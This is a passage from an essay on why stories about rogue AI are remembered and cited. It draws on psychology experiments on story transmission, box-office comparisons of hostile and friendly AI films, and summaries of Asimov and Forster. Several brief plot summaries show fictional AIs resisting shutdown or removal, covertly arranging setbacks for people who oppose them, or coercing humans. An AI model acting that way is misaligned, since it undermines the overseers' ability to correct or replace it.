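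Negatively biased credulity applies more to claims about the real world than to films, since people can enjoy and remember *The Matrix* without believing it happened. The bias could make people more willing to accept that a real AI might turn on its makers, and those who do may find the films more worth mentioning.

### Danger against other bad news

A threat bias favours danger over other bad news, so it would give a story about an AI uprising an advantage over a sad story about a man who kills himself over an automaton. If rogue-AI stories did well only because they contain bad news, the two should do equally well. Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, tested for a threat bias using transmission chains in which people only chose what to pass on, so the task required hardly any memory.

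In an experiment described by ACSH, an American organisation that comments on health research, 25 people read an eight-sentence description of a product, such as hair dye or running shoes. Two sentences mentioned a danger, two mentioned some other fault and four were neutral. Each person chose seven sentences to share, the next 25 people chose six of those seven, and so on for five rounds. People passed on the dangers most often, even when the description called them rare or gave them a 2% chance. When the researchers added good points that nearly always applied, people still passed on the dangers most, with the good points a close second. People also wanted to hear more about the unlikely dangers 63% of the time, compared with 38% for the other faults and 34% for the good points.

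The low odds of harm made little difference to what people shared. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls this surprising, because one might expect people to share what is most likely to be useful. The finding suggests that a robot uprising doesn't have to seem likely for people to think it worth mentioning. But describing a hair dye is a kind of advice, so people may feel obliged to mention the burns, an obligation they don't have when they talk about films.

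People may pass on warnings partly because doing so makes them look competent. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, asked Americans to read two nearly identical descriptions and say which writer seemed more competent. In one pair, about a trek in the Amazon, one writer mentioned leeches that can cause deep burns, and the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. Of the 111 people who took long enough to have read the texts properly, 73% chose the writer who warned about leeches and 22% chose the other. The result was similar (71% to 25%) when the second writer mentioned the region's poverty and lack of schools instead of birds and flowers, so bad news without danger did not make a writer seem as competent as a warning did.

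The other results were less clear. One test used a recipe for wildebeest stew, where the only "danger" was that the meat would turn bitter. People preferred the writer who warned about this by only about 62 to 45, which could be chance. When people read the descriptions one at a time, their first ratings were no higher for the text with the warning, so the effect depends on a direct comparison. The writer who gave the warning also seemed less pleasant. The research does little to explain why people remember Skynet. At most, it helps explain why somebody who brings up Skynet in a debate about AI might seem better informed than an opponent who talks only about the benefits.

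Acerbi's second experiment casts some doubt on threat bias. Another 1,200 people read the same stories used in the chains and said whether they would share them online. The odds of sharing the version with bad news were nearly twice those for the neutral version, whether people imagined sharing it anonymously or with friends. Danger made no reliable difference. Threat therefore helped when people retold a story from memory but not when they chose whether to share it. Blaine and Boyer, by contrast, had found a strong preference for danger in a test based on choice. Acerbi's participants were only saying what they would do, though, and they declined to share most of the stories.

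The kind of danger may matter as well. According to Stubbersfield, people notice snakes and spiders more readily than modern threats such as weapons. People also remember words better after judging how useful each would be for surviving in a foreign grassland, but one study found no such benefit with a more modern scene. This difference might be another reason audiences remember the killer in *The Terminator*, who stalks a woman like a predator, better than they remember the computer inside a mountain that sent him, though he also has far more screen time.

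### Good deeds and polite conversation

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*. They wrote two versions of each short story, with the same outcome caused deliberately in one and accidentally in the other. In one story, Nigel has to walk home in the rain because somebody has slashed his bicycle tyre or, in the other version, because a thorn has punctured it. Ten chains of four people retold ten such stories.

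Overall, the deliberate versions survived no better than the accidental ones. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to the difference between a machine that revolts and one that breaks down, and it doesn't support the idea that malice is easier to remember. The stories people rated as morally good survived best, and a high rating for moral badness made no difference.

The study had only 40 participants, most of them young women, and some of its results point the other way. For example, stories that made people angry survived better than stories about happiness or gratitude. But the researchers found the same advantage for good deeds in a second study, with 36 new people and partly new stories. This time, electrodes on the participants' palms measured how strongly they reacted while reading. Stories that provoked a stronger reaction survived slightly less well. This result was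 shaky, but it doesn't fit the idea that people remember *The Terminator* because it is exciting.

If people remember good deeds best, that could favour either stories about helpful robots or stories about rogue AI. WALL-E's care for the seedling should then be remembered longer than HAL's murders, but rogue-AI stories contain good deeds too. In *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese dies protecting a woman he has crossed time to save. A plot with a monstrous machine gives its human characters many chances to be brave, while a mild story about a helpful robot may give them none.

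People also favor negative stories less when choosing what to pass on than when remembering. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*, van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018) gave Americans short stories and asked which they would pass on. People chose positive, calm stories more often than negative, exciting ones about threats and social conflict. The researchers concluded that none of the major theories easily explained their results.

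Stubbersfield suggests that the disagreement comes from treating memory and conversation as one thing. The evidence for an advantage of negativity and threat is strongest in studies of what people notice and remember. When people choose what to tell, they think about the listener. They avoid giving bad news to strangers, for fear of spoiling the mood or looking bad, and are more willing to share it with friends. In one experiment that Stubbersfield cites, bad news lost its advantage when the listener was present.

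The distinction helps explain rogue-AI stories, because the two tendencies need not cancel out. Someone may remember a frightening film for years but rarely mention it until a journalist asks about killer AI or a friend describes a chatbot that misbehaved. The politeness that keeps people from sharing real bad news may also hardly apply to fiction, since a story about a robot murdering an imaginary crew is unlikely to upset anyone. No experiment described here tested that idea.

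Stories also spread because of who tells them. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared this effect with that of content, using two invented creation myths, one about an abandoned child and the other about two jealous siblings at sea. British and American participants heard one myth in a prestigious English accent and the other in a less prestigious regional accent. After each recording, participants played a memory game for about five minutes, to stop them rehearsing, and then retold the myth aloud.

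A prestigious accent helped people remember a story, but content about social relationships, survival, negative emotion and breaches of ordinary biology helped more. The finding counts slightly against the tradition explanation, if tradition means that people repeat whatever prestigious storytellers have said. But an accent is a weak form of prestige compared with the fame of *Frankenstein*, and each person retold the story only once, so the study can't show what would happen as a story passed through many people. Social content did well in other studies too. In one that Stubbersfield describes, it survived retelling better than information about threats, which suggests that stories about relationships with AI, such as *Her*, may also spread well.

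### A machine with a will

Rogue-AI stories may also be memorable because a thinking machine is a strange idea. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked on the threat experiments, argued in the 1990s that people sort the world into a few basic categories, such as person, animal, plant and object, and expect certain things of each. An idea that breaks one or two of these expectations and keeps the rest is "minimally counterintuitive". *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind’s Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* uses the usual example, a ghost. A ghost passes through walls but has beliefs and wishes like a person, so people can easily guess what it will do. A ghost that knew nothing and could never affect the world would break too many expectations, and there would be nothing to say about it.

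A computer with a will of its own fits the description well. Objects don't normally want anything, but once an audience accepts that this one does, they can understand the rest from what they know about people. For instance, they don't need an explanation of why HAL is afraid of being switched off.

There is good evidence for the general effect. Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, ran memory experiments in France, Gabon and Nepal, and Stubbersfield, in a review, treats their results as evidence that the effect holds across cultures. Other studies have found that the effect depends on the strange idea fitting coherently into the story.

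Porubanova, Shaw and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *Memory for Expectation-Violating Concepts* (2014). They showed Czech and American students 48 two-word ideas for a second and a half each, tested their memory soon afterwards, and about a month later tested which ideas they recognised.

| Kind of idea | Examples | Recalled soon afterwards (of 16) | Recognised a month later (of 16) |
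|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but possible | illiterate teacher, wooden bottle | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Impossible for its category | speaking cat, worried chair | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary | smart chemist, green pencil | 4.1 | 5.6 |

The students remembered ideas that broke the rules of their category worst at first, and better than ordinary ideas only after a month. Among the rule-breaking ideas, they remembered impossible people and animals better than impossible plants and objects. A thinking computer belongs with the "worried chair" and the "stalking table", among the ideas that did worst in the first test. But the students saw two-word phrases on a screen, not stories, and a character with a voice and a motive may seem more like a person than an object.

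In any case, the effect does not favor machines that kill, because C-3PO fits the description as well as HAL does, just as both fit Kang's broken categories.

A broader theory has the same difficulty. Dubourg and Baumard (2022), in *Why and How Did Narrative Fictions Evolve?*, argue that writers hold an audience by exaggerating things that already attract attention, much as a cheesecake exaggerates the sweetness of ripe fruit. They list aggressive AI among the staples of science fiction, and say that its worlds are dark because writers want to entertain people rather than forecast the future. On this view, monsters exploit the mind's system for detecting predators. But Dubourg and Baumard also list Mickey Mouse, whose big head and round eyes exploit the attention people pay to babies. The theory therefore predicts adorable robots as well as murderous ones. This explains well why Oliveira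 and Yadollahi found so many film robots at one extreme or the other, but it doesn't explain well why people talk more about the murderous ones.

### Why hits seem typical

Even if people remember rogue-AI stories only slightly better than other AI stories, the difference can distort their idea of what most AI stories are like. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, some people heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard a list with the sexes swapped. Most listeners thought their list contained more names of the famous sex, although it contained fewer.

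The same may be true of AI films. The largest count suggests that about half of them have a villainous AI. But if most of the films people can name have one, people who judge by the examples they remember would say that AI is "almost always" the villain. Some critics think that vivid films distort judgments of real risk in the same way.

Availability would help friendly robots just as much if they were the famous ones, so something else must first put hostile machines ahead, such as better box office returns or a slight bias in memory. Repetition then adds to the lead, as when newspapers habitually use the Terminator as an illustration.

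### An experiment with AI stories

None of the experiments described here compared rogue-AI stories with milder ones. Those in Stubbersfield's review mostly used urban legends, rumours, folktales and news. Such a comparison would be easy to run, and someone may already have done it.

Researchers could write a story about a computer that runs a hospital, in four versions of equal length. In the first, the computer decides to lock the doors and three patients die. In the second, a flood causes the doors to lock and the same three patients die. In the third, a staff member orders the computer to lock the doors. In the fourth, nobody is in danger, but a patient who has become fond of the computer goes home and forgets it.

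If people remembered the revolt better than the flood and the human order, the rebellion itself would make the story memorable. If they remembered all three deadly versions equally well, and better than the sad one, any danger would make a story easier to remember, and films about accidents and misuse should be as memorable as *The Terminator*. If they remembered all four equally well, memory would explain little of the success of rogue-AI stories.

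Each version should also include one ambiguous detail, such as lights that flicker just before midnight. The researchers could then see whether people turn it into a sign of what the computer wants, much as participants in the experiment by Bebbington and colleagues turned ambiguous events into negative ones. The study would need perhaps three different stories to avoid depending on one plot. Using 60 chains of three people, as in Acerbi's study, for each version of each story would require 2,160 participants. At the 48 pence Acerbi paid each person, they would cost about £1,000.

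The hardest problem in testing this with AI stories would be that nearly everyone already knows the plot. Stubbersfield describes experiments in which individuals remembered surprising details well at first, but the stories drifted towards what people expected as they passed from person to person. After a century of stories about robot uprisings, many people expect a fictional computer to revolt. If participants remembered the revolt best, that might only show how well they knew *The Terminator*. The researchers would have to ask each person which AI films they had seen and check whether people who had seen hardly any also remembered the revolt best.

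## Do hostile machines sell better than friendly ones?

Memory can explain which films people mention years later, but studios must choose films before anyone has seen them. The director Lana Wachowski, who made *The Matrix* with her sister Lilly, blames this for the sameness of films. The Royal Society quotes her as saying that "originality cannot be economically modelled". If studios rely on past hits, a hit about a killer machine should lead to more films about killer machines.

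The droids in *Star Wars* are loyal, but the film's success didn't quite lead to more friendly machines. Stat Significant credits the film with showing that science fiction could make money, which cleared the way for *Alien*, *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. All three have artificial people who kill or try to. The studios seem to have copied the genre and the effects but not the friendly robots. If money explains that, hostile machines must have some advantage of their own.

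### What a hostile machine offers a studio

A rebellious computer is both the marvel that draws people in and the trouble that every plot needs. A story about a friendly machine needs a separate enemy, such as the masked man in *Big Hero 6* or the ship's autopilot in *WALL-E*. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) also suggests that the rebel has a "Luciferian appeal", which may be true. But not needing a separate enemy is only a small advantage, since screenwriters can easily invent a human villain.

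Machine villains also have no nationality, whereas a Russian or Chinese villain might put off some of a film's foreign audience. This matters more as studios earn more abroad. According to *Box Office History for Terminator Movies*, on the film-finance website The Numbers, the first *Terminator* film made about 51% of its gross outside the United States and Canada, *Terminator 2* made 61%, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) made 79%. Stat Significant raises the question of whether AI will replace Soviet Russia and 1940s Germany as Hollywood's standard villain for the next thirty years. But aliens and zombies have no nationality either, so this is a reason to avoid national enemies rather than a reason to choose machines.

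Heroes can also destroy hundreds of machines without spilling blood. The Avengers fight their way through an army of robots in *Age of Ultron*, and The Numbers' *Avengers: Age of Ultron (2015)* lists the film as PG-13, a rating that lets American cinemas sell tickets to children. The film would have had more trouble getting that rating if the heroes had done the same to people.

A machine army suits special effects. Stat Significant argues that studios now compete with streaming by offering what looks best on a big screen, such as costly action scenes and computer-generated images, and that superpowered robots suit this strategy. Friendly robots suit it just as well, though, as in the *Transformers* films, which have giant robots on both sides.

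Sequels are easier with a machine because a factory can always build another. The killer in *The Terminator* is crushed in a hydraulic press, and Arnold Schwarzenegger returns in the next film as a different unit of the same model. A studio can bring back its star and its threat without explaining how anyone survived. The droids of *Star Wars* have lasted even longer on the same principle.

World Literature Today offers another reason why the gloomy message doesn't put people off. It quotes the French director François Truffaut, who said that "every film about war ends up being pro-war", because drama makes war exciting. On this view, films about rogue AI can sell a warning against building such a machine because they also make the machine thrilling. This is a good explanation of why people enjoy *The Terminator*, but it doesn't imply that they would enjoy *WALL-E* less.

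### Why the machine usually has a body

The Royal Society gives several explanations for why most fictional AI looks human. People, at least in the West, regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to give other intelligent beings they imagine a human form, as they did with gods, angels and demons. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. C-3PO works as a translator and diplomat, so it seems natural for him to look like a metal version of one.

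Film adds a practical reason, because it needs something to show on screen. Audiences go to see actors in human dramas, and the simplest way to put a machine into one is to have an actor play it. Viewers of the television series *Westworld* find it easy to identify with its robots because human actors play them, showing human emotions in a familiar plot about escape. M3GAN, the murderous doll of the 2023 film, needs two performers, and the sequel's cast list credits both Amie Donald and Jenna Davis with the role.

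This last explanation probably matters most on screen. The Royal Society's examples of AI without a body come from books: Forster's Machine, the mainframe in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, and the Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. A novelist can give a computer a personality with a few lines of dialogue. Animators have similar freedom because they don't have to fit an actor inside the machine. WALL-E is a box on treads with binoculars for eyes, and Baymax, the robot in *Big Hero 6*, looks much like a balloon.

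The Entity, the villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, shows how hard it is to dramatize a villain without a body. Stat Significant found the first hour of *The Final Reckoning* surprisingly talky, with scene after scene of characters debating the plans of an enemy nobody can see. It also found that the Entity lacked the charisma of a human villain like Hans Gruber in *Die Hard*.

Bodies also bring stereotypes. The Royal Society complains that screen AI tends to be hyper-sexualised, either as a muscular, aggressive man like the Terminator or as a conventionally beautiful woman like Ava in *Ex Machina*. Studios have cast people who look like that in all kinds of films for a century. A body makes a friendly machine easier to film too, so the need for bodies explains why films have so many robots but not why the robots attack.

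### Fifteen films

The obvious test is to compare box-office takings. The figures below come from The Numbers, which publishes them in lists such as *"Artificial Intelligence" Movies* and *Box Office History for M3GAN Movies*, and on pages about single films such as *Mercy (2026)*, *The Wild Robot (2024)* and *Big Hero 6 (2014)*. The budget is the cost of making the film, without advertising. The last column is the worldwide gross divided by the budget. Inflation hardly affects this ratio, because a film's budget and gross date from roughly the same year.

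| Film | Budget ($m) | Worldwide gross ($m) | Gross ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile machine** | | | |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | 6.4 | 78.0 | 12.2 |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | 100 | 515.3 | 5.2 |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | 65 | 466.3 | 7.2 |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | 365 | 1,400 | 3.8 |
| *M3GAN* (2023) | 12 | 181.8 | 15.1 |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | 400 | 591.4 | 1.5 |
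| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | 25 | 39.2 | 1.6 |
| *Mercy* (2026) | 60 | 53.7 | 0.9 |
| **Friendly machine** | | | |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | 180 | 532.5 | 3.0 |
| *Big Hero 6* (2014) | 165 | about 650 | 3.9 |
| *The Wild Robot* (2024) | 78 | 334.6 | 4.3 |
| **Mixed** | | | |
| *Her* (2013) | 23 | 48.0 | 2.1 |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | 13 | 38.3 | 2.9 |
| *The Creator* (2023) | 80 | 104.3 | 1.3 |
| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | 180 | 142.1 | 0.8 |

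"Hostile" and "friendly" are rough labels. *Terminator 2* has machines on both sides, and so does *M3GAN 2.0*, in which the doll's inventor revives her to stop a deadlier robot. The AI judge in *Mercy* may execute the hero, but people gave it the job of trying him.

Whether hostile machines sell better depends on how returns are calculated. The median ratio of gross to budget is 4.5 for the hostile films and 3.9 for the friendly ones. Taken together, though, the eight hostile films grossed $3.20 for every dollar of budget, against $3.60 for the three friendly films. The results differ because the cheapest films have the best ratios. *M3GAN* and *The Terminator* cost less than $20 million between them, so they raise the hostile median considerably but barely affect the total. Without them, the hostile median drops to 2.7.

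A cheap film can reach a ratio of gross to budget that an expensive one can't. To match *M3GAN*'s ratio, *Age of Ultron* would have had to gross about $5.5 billion, roughly twice what *Avengers: Endgame* made. A high ratio therefore reflects the size of the budget as much as the appeal of the machine.

The hostile films also range from 0.9 to 15.1, a spread far wider than the gap between the two groups. All three friendly films did respectably, but with so few, one failure would change the comparison.

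Films with similar budgets give a better comparison. *Terminator Genisys* and the friendlier *Big Hero 6* came out within eight months of each other and cost $155 million and $165 million. *Terminator Genisys* grossed $432 million and *Big Hero 6* about $650 million. *The Wild Robot*, which cost $78 million, made three times as much as *The Creator* and six times as much as *Mercy*, which had fairly similar budgets. But *The Matrix* cost $65 million in 1999 and made more than all three, even before adjusting for inflation. With budgets of around $25 million, *Her* made slightly more than *M3GAN 2.0*. The hostile side has a very big hit only at around $12 million, with *M3GAN*.

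### What the grosses leave out

A film's gross is what audiences pay for tickets, and cinemas keep a large part of it. ScreenProfits, a small website, roughly estimates that the studio received about $285 million from *Big Hero 6* ticket sales, or 43% of the total. At that rate, a film must gross about 2.3 times its production budget for the studio's share to cover that budget. Five of the eight hostile films and all three friendly ones reached that multiple, but *Ex Machina* is the only mixed film that did.

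Advertising can add a great deal to a film's cost. SunStar's *Big movies of 2026 that flopped at the box office* reports that *Digger*, a dark comedy with Tom Cruise, cost between $125 million and $180 million and might lose as much as $245 million once marketing is included.

Films also earn money after they leave cinemas. ScreenProfits estimates that *Big Hero 6* brought in another $93 million from discs, downloads, television and streaming. The Numbers estimates American sales of *The Terminator* (1984) on Blu-ray alone at $10.9 million, more than the film cost to make. That figure excludes earlier videotape and DVD sales. Films on streaming services may have no gross at all. The Numbers lists *Atlas* (2024), a Netflix film with a rogue AI, without any figures.

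Toy sales may give friendly machines the advantage. Stat Significant remarks that some AI characters exist to sell toys at Disney World, and a child is more likely to want a Baymax than a HAL. The figures in the table don't include toy sales. A studio that knows its merchandise income could prefer a friendly robot even if the hostile one sold slightly more tickets.

Even the budgets are uncertain. The Numbers' *Movie Budgets* warns that studios try to keep them secret and use accounting tricks to inflate or reduce them. Stephen Follows' *No-one knows how much movies cost to make anymore* cites the 2019 *Downton Abbey* film, whose budget one trade publication put at $20 million and another at $13 million. An error of that size could raise the ratio for *WALL-E* from 3.0 to 4.6, so the gap between 3.9 and 4.5 is too small to be meaningful.

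Gross takings give some indication of a film's reach once they are adjusted for inflation. The Numbers estimates that *The Terminator*'s American and Canadian takings, $38 million at the time, would be about $128 million in recent money. *The Wild Robot* took $144 million there, and *WALL-E* took $224 million in 2008, before any adjustment. So each of those friendly-robot films probably drew more people to cinemas in North America than the original *Terminator* did. *Terminator 2*, however, took $519 million there after adjustment, according to The Numbers' *Movie Comparison*. Cinema takings also surely understate the first film's audience, because people have been able to watch it on television and video for forty years. Still, the film that newspapers use to illustrate AI safety wasn't an especially big hit when it came out.

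### Films that nobody remembers

A table of famous films is a biased sample, because films become famous partly by making money. Judging the commercial appeal of killer machines from hits like *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* understates the risk, because it leaves out the flops. *Afraid* (2024), about a home assistant that takes over a family's life, had the same $12 million budget as *M3GAN* and grossed $9 million. *Stealth* (2005), about a robot fighter plane that stops obeying orders, cost $138 million and grossed $76 million.

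The Numbers has a broader list of AI films, though an odd one that includes the first *SpongeBob* film and leaves out the 1984 *Terminator*. It gives both a budget and a worldwide gross for about 35 films, six of which grossed less than they cost. Four of the six feature hostile machines: *Afraid*, *Stealth*, *The Matrix Resurrections* and a *Universal Soldier* sequel. The others are *Tron: Ares* and *A.X.L.*, about a boy and his robot dog. This can't show that films about hostile machines fail more often, since the list may include more of them, but it does show that a hostile machine doesn't guarantee a film will earn back its budget.

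Among low-grossing films, whether the machine is hostile or friendly seems to make no difference. *Singularity* (2017), in which a supercomputer decides to wipe out humanity, grossed $252,076. *Marjorie Prime* (2017), a quiet drama about holograms of the dead, grossed $224,845.

### Franchise, horror and spectacle

Peiro and colleagues also recorded each film's budget and takings. They don't publish the totals for each group, but they say the "support" group, dominated by *Star Wars*, stands out for substantial budgets and high takings. For example, *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* (2015) grossed $2.06 billion, almost as much as the $2.07 billion grossed by all six films in the *Terminator* series, the mainstay of the "antagonist" group. Adjusting for inflation would help the older *Terminator* films, but the comparison would still be lopsided.

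The *Star Wars* comparison weakens the idea that an action film needs a machine as its enemy, but it doesn't show that friendliness sells, because *The Force Awakens* also has space battles, a masked villain and four decades of goodwill. In the most successful films with robots, the enemies are human or alien and the robots help. *Iron Man 3*, whose hero relies on a courteous AI butler, made $1.2 billion. The second Avengers film, which replaced the first film's alien enemies with a rogue AI, made $1.4 billion, but The Numbers' *China Box Office for Avengers* notes that some people considered this a disappointment after the first film broke records.

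Sequels with the same hostile machine mostly sell less well relative to their cost, which suggests that hostility isn't what sells. The ratios of earnings to cost for the *Terminator* films, in order, are 12.2, 5.2, 2.5, 1.8, 2.8 and 1.4. For the *Matrix* films they are 7.2, 4.9, 2.8 and 0.8. Thompson (2026), in *An Iconic Sci-fi Franchise Ended 7 Years Ago With a Flop*, reports that people generally think well of *Terminator: Dark Fate*, yet it made less than any other sequel in the series.

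Studios probably went on making films about hostile machines because the takings were predictable. The three *Terminator* films released between 2003 and 2015 each grossed between $365 million and $433 million, although the series changed directors and Schwarzenegger hardly appears in the middle one. A studio that can count on $400 million can plan around it, even if the film is expensive. Wachowski made this point about economic models, and she later put it into *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), which she directed. In the film, a character explains that Warner Bros, the real studio behind the series, has decided to make a sequel, and says, "We're still telling the same stories we've always told." The film cost $190 million and grossed $160 million, so a sequel's takings are not always predictable.

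The two *M3GAN* films come closest to a controlled experiment. They share a murderous doll, a leading actress and a director, but the second film has two dangerous robots instead of one. The first made fifteen times its budget, and the second made less than twice its budget. Fangoria's *M3GAN 2.0 Is The Summer’s Big Horror Box Office Bummer* credits much of the first film's success to the doll's dance, which spread widely online, and points out that the sequel faced more competition in the summer. Slasher Shack's *Horror at the Box Office* adds that the sequel moved from horror to action and got mediocre reviews. Two films aren't enough to separate these causes, but the robots' hostility can't explain why the first film did better, since the sequel had more of it.

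Horror is a better candidate. Horror films are usually cheap to make, and their audiences forgive a lot. Fortune's *Horror box office blows past $1 billion* (2025) reported the milestone in September. Three months later, *Five Nights at Freddy's 2* had the biggest weekend ever for a film opening just after Thanksgiving, despite the bad reviews described in Bahr's *Atrocious reviews can’t stop ‘Five Nights at Freddy’s Sequel’* (2025). Its monsters look like killer robots, but they are mechanical animals at a pizza restaurant, possessed by the ghosts of murdered children. Audiences for this kind of film evidently need a threat, though not necessarily artificial intelligence, so a writer who puts a robot into a horror film will almost always make it dangerous.

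All three friendly films in the table are animated and meant for children, and none of the hostile ones is, so the table compares cartoons with action and horror at least as much as it compares friendly machines with hostile ones. *The Wild Robot* also came out in a strong year for family films. ABC News' *'Megalopolis' flops, 'The Wild Robot' soars at box office* (2024) quotes a film consultant, David A. Gross, who expected them to take $6 billion worldwide that year. Good family films also tend to keep selling tickets after their opening weekend. *The Wild Robot* earned about four times its opening weekend in North America, while *M3GAN 2.0* and *Mercy* earned a little over twice theirs. *The Wild Robot* became the second-highest-grossing film of 2024 that wasn't a sequel, according to Animation Magazine's *‘The Wild Robot’ Passes $300M Worldwide* (2024).

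Studios probably choose a genre first, then, and the machine's temperament follows from it. The Numbers' list fits this idea. Of its 72 AI titles, 22 are action films, 17 are thrillers and 5 are horror, so about 60% belong to genres that need an enemy. Only five are dramas and one is a romantic comedy. But the list can't show which decision came first. A writer who starts with a rebellious computer will naturally end up with a thriller, and may have chosen that premise because of *2001* or *The Terminator*.

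Hostile machines have their clearest commercial advantage in low-budget horror. A studio can make a film about a frightening doll for $12 million and occasionally earn fifteen times as much, and no equally cheap genre does so well with kind robots. *Her* won an Academy Award for its screenplay but grossed only about twice its budget. The advantage disappears at large budgets, because films about friendly robots can rely on family audiences, toy sales and long cinema runs.

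Recent films about hostile machines have done poorly, with *The Final Reckoning*, *M3GAN 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and *Mercy* all disappointing between May 2025 and January 2026. These results are weak evidence that audiences are tired of AI on screen now that they have so much of it in their lives, because each film had other problems. *Mercy* was the top film in North America on its first weekend, but a winter storm had kept much of the country at home, as Coyle (2026) reports in *‘Lord of the Rings’ cracks top 10 in wintry box office weekend*. According to Looper's *Why Chris Pratt's Mercy Bombed At The Box Office*, several things were also wrong with the production from the start. Many films without a hostile machine failed in 2026 too, including *Supergirl*, which cost $170 million and grossed $126 million.

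Studios may still conclude that hostile machines sell better. But the Royal Society points out that one unconventional hit can become the model for later films. The Numbers lists *Klara and the Sun*, about a gentle robot who keeps a sick girl company, among the AI films that have been announced.

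## What happens in the milder stories, and why are they cited less?

Klara, the gentle robot of *Klara and the Sun*, never harms anyone, but the novel is still sad. Other milder stories about AI are similar in that something usually goes wrong without leading to a war. They fall roughly into four groups: robots get into trouble by following their rules, machines look after people too well, people and machines become attached to each other, or machines run the government.

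### Rules that misfire

Isaac Asimov started writing robot stories in 1939 to combat the Frankenstein complex. Notes from Aberystwyth University quote his argument that people build protection into every dangerous thing they make. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so a robot would have safeguards too. His were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out with his editor, John W. Campbell:

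1. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other laws.

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to state all three laws of robotics in full, and its plot depends on how they interact. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury to assess whether to reopen a mining station that has been empty for ten years. The equipment that shields them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a pool of selenium seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy is running in circles around the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

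Powell works out why. Volcanic gas near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, and Speedy is mostly iron. The manufacturer gave him an unusually strong Third Law because he cost as much as a battleship. Donovan had given the order casually, so the Second Law pushed Speedy forward only weakly. The danger increases as he gets closer, and at a certain distance the two laws cancel out.

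The story has no figures, but we can illustrate the mechanism with invented ones. Suppose Speedy's urge to retreat is 10 at the pool and falls by 2 with every mile away from it, while Donovan's order pushes him forward with a strength of 4.

- Three miles out, the urge to retreat is also 4 (10 − 2 × 3), so Speedy gets no closer and circles.
- An urgent order with a strength of 12 would outweigh the danger everywhere, and he would fetch the selenium.
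- A cheaper robot, whose urge to retreat reached only 3 at the pool, would obey even the casual order.

The engineers first try to scare Speedy away by having two old robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. He backs off but returns as the gas drifts away. In the invented example, gas that added 2 to his urge to retreat would move the balance from three miles to four, and he would return to three when it cleared.

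Powell then walks out into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for about twenty minutes, and goes too far to get back alone. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs. Speedy is back in 42 minutes, and Powell says the trouble wasn't his fault.

In Asimov's "Runaround," the robot Speedy malfunctions because the manufacturer had strengthened one law and Donovan had been careless about another. But the rescue works only because nothing can weaken the First Law in Speedy's brain. Asimov assumed that engineers could build such a law into a mind, which writers of rogue-AI stories doubt.

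Asimov's readers may have needed less persuading than he thought. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* finds little evidence of a Frankenstein complex in the robot stories published around 1940. In one from 1938, a man marries the ideal mechanical woman, and in others robots sacrifice themselves. Asimov was complaining about what he had read during the 1930s, though, and some of the encyclopedia's examples from early in that decade support him. In one, a robot has designs on its inventor's daughter, and in another, a robot takes over the world. Still, other writers had already begun to turn against such stories.

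The Three Laws also gave Asimov story ideas, and the University of Michigan quotes him as relieved that he could always find a new angle in their sixty-one words. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, the machines that plan the world economy have decided to protect humanity as a whole. They arrange small professional setbacks for the people who want to get rid of them, and Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, approves.

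In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a computer reasons in almost the same way but sends robots into the streets to force people indoors. The studio had turned Asimov's stories, the best known of those written against the idea of a robot revolt, into a film about one. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says the film offended his fans by flouting the Three Laws.

### Care that smothers

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and conversation at the touch of a button. Seton Hill University's *Nov. 1, 1909* notes that Forster is not usually thought of as a science fiction writer and that the story came out between *A Room with a View* and *Howards End*.

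The main character, Vashti, gives lectures from her room to an audience she never meets. Her son Kuno breaks the rules by climbing to the surface, and later warns her that the Machine is stopping. Vashti first notices gasping noises in the music and complains to the repair committee. It promises to forward her complaint, and she soon hears the noises as part of the tune. People also get used to mouldy fruit and smelly bath water. They protest when their beds stop appearing, until the committee admits that the repair system itself needs repairing. Officials ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. Then all communication fails, and the silence kills thousands of people who have never experienced it.

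Nobody is in charge of the Machine in *The Machine Stops*. Each worker knows one part of it, and no one alive understands the whole. It is "served with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", and the governing committee only announces changes it couldn't have prevented.

The Machine does use force once, when long white tubes from its repair system drag Kuno back underground and kill a woman who comes to help him. This is the closest Forster comes to a rogue AI, but he leaves it unclear whether anything in the Machine means to kill her. Kuno believes the Machine would let people die if it could manage without them.

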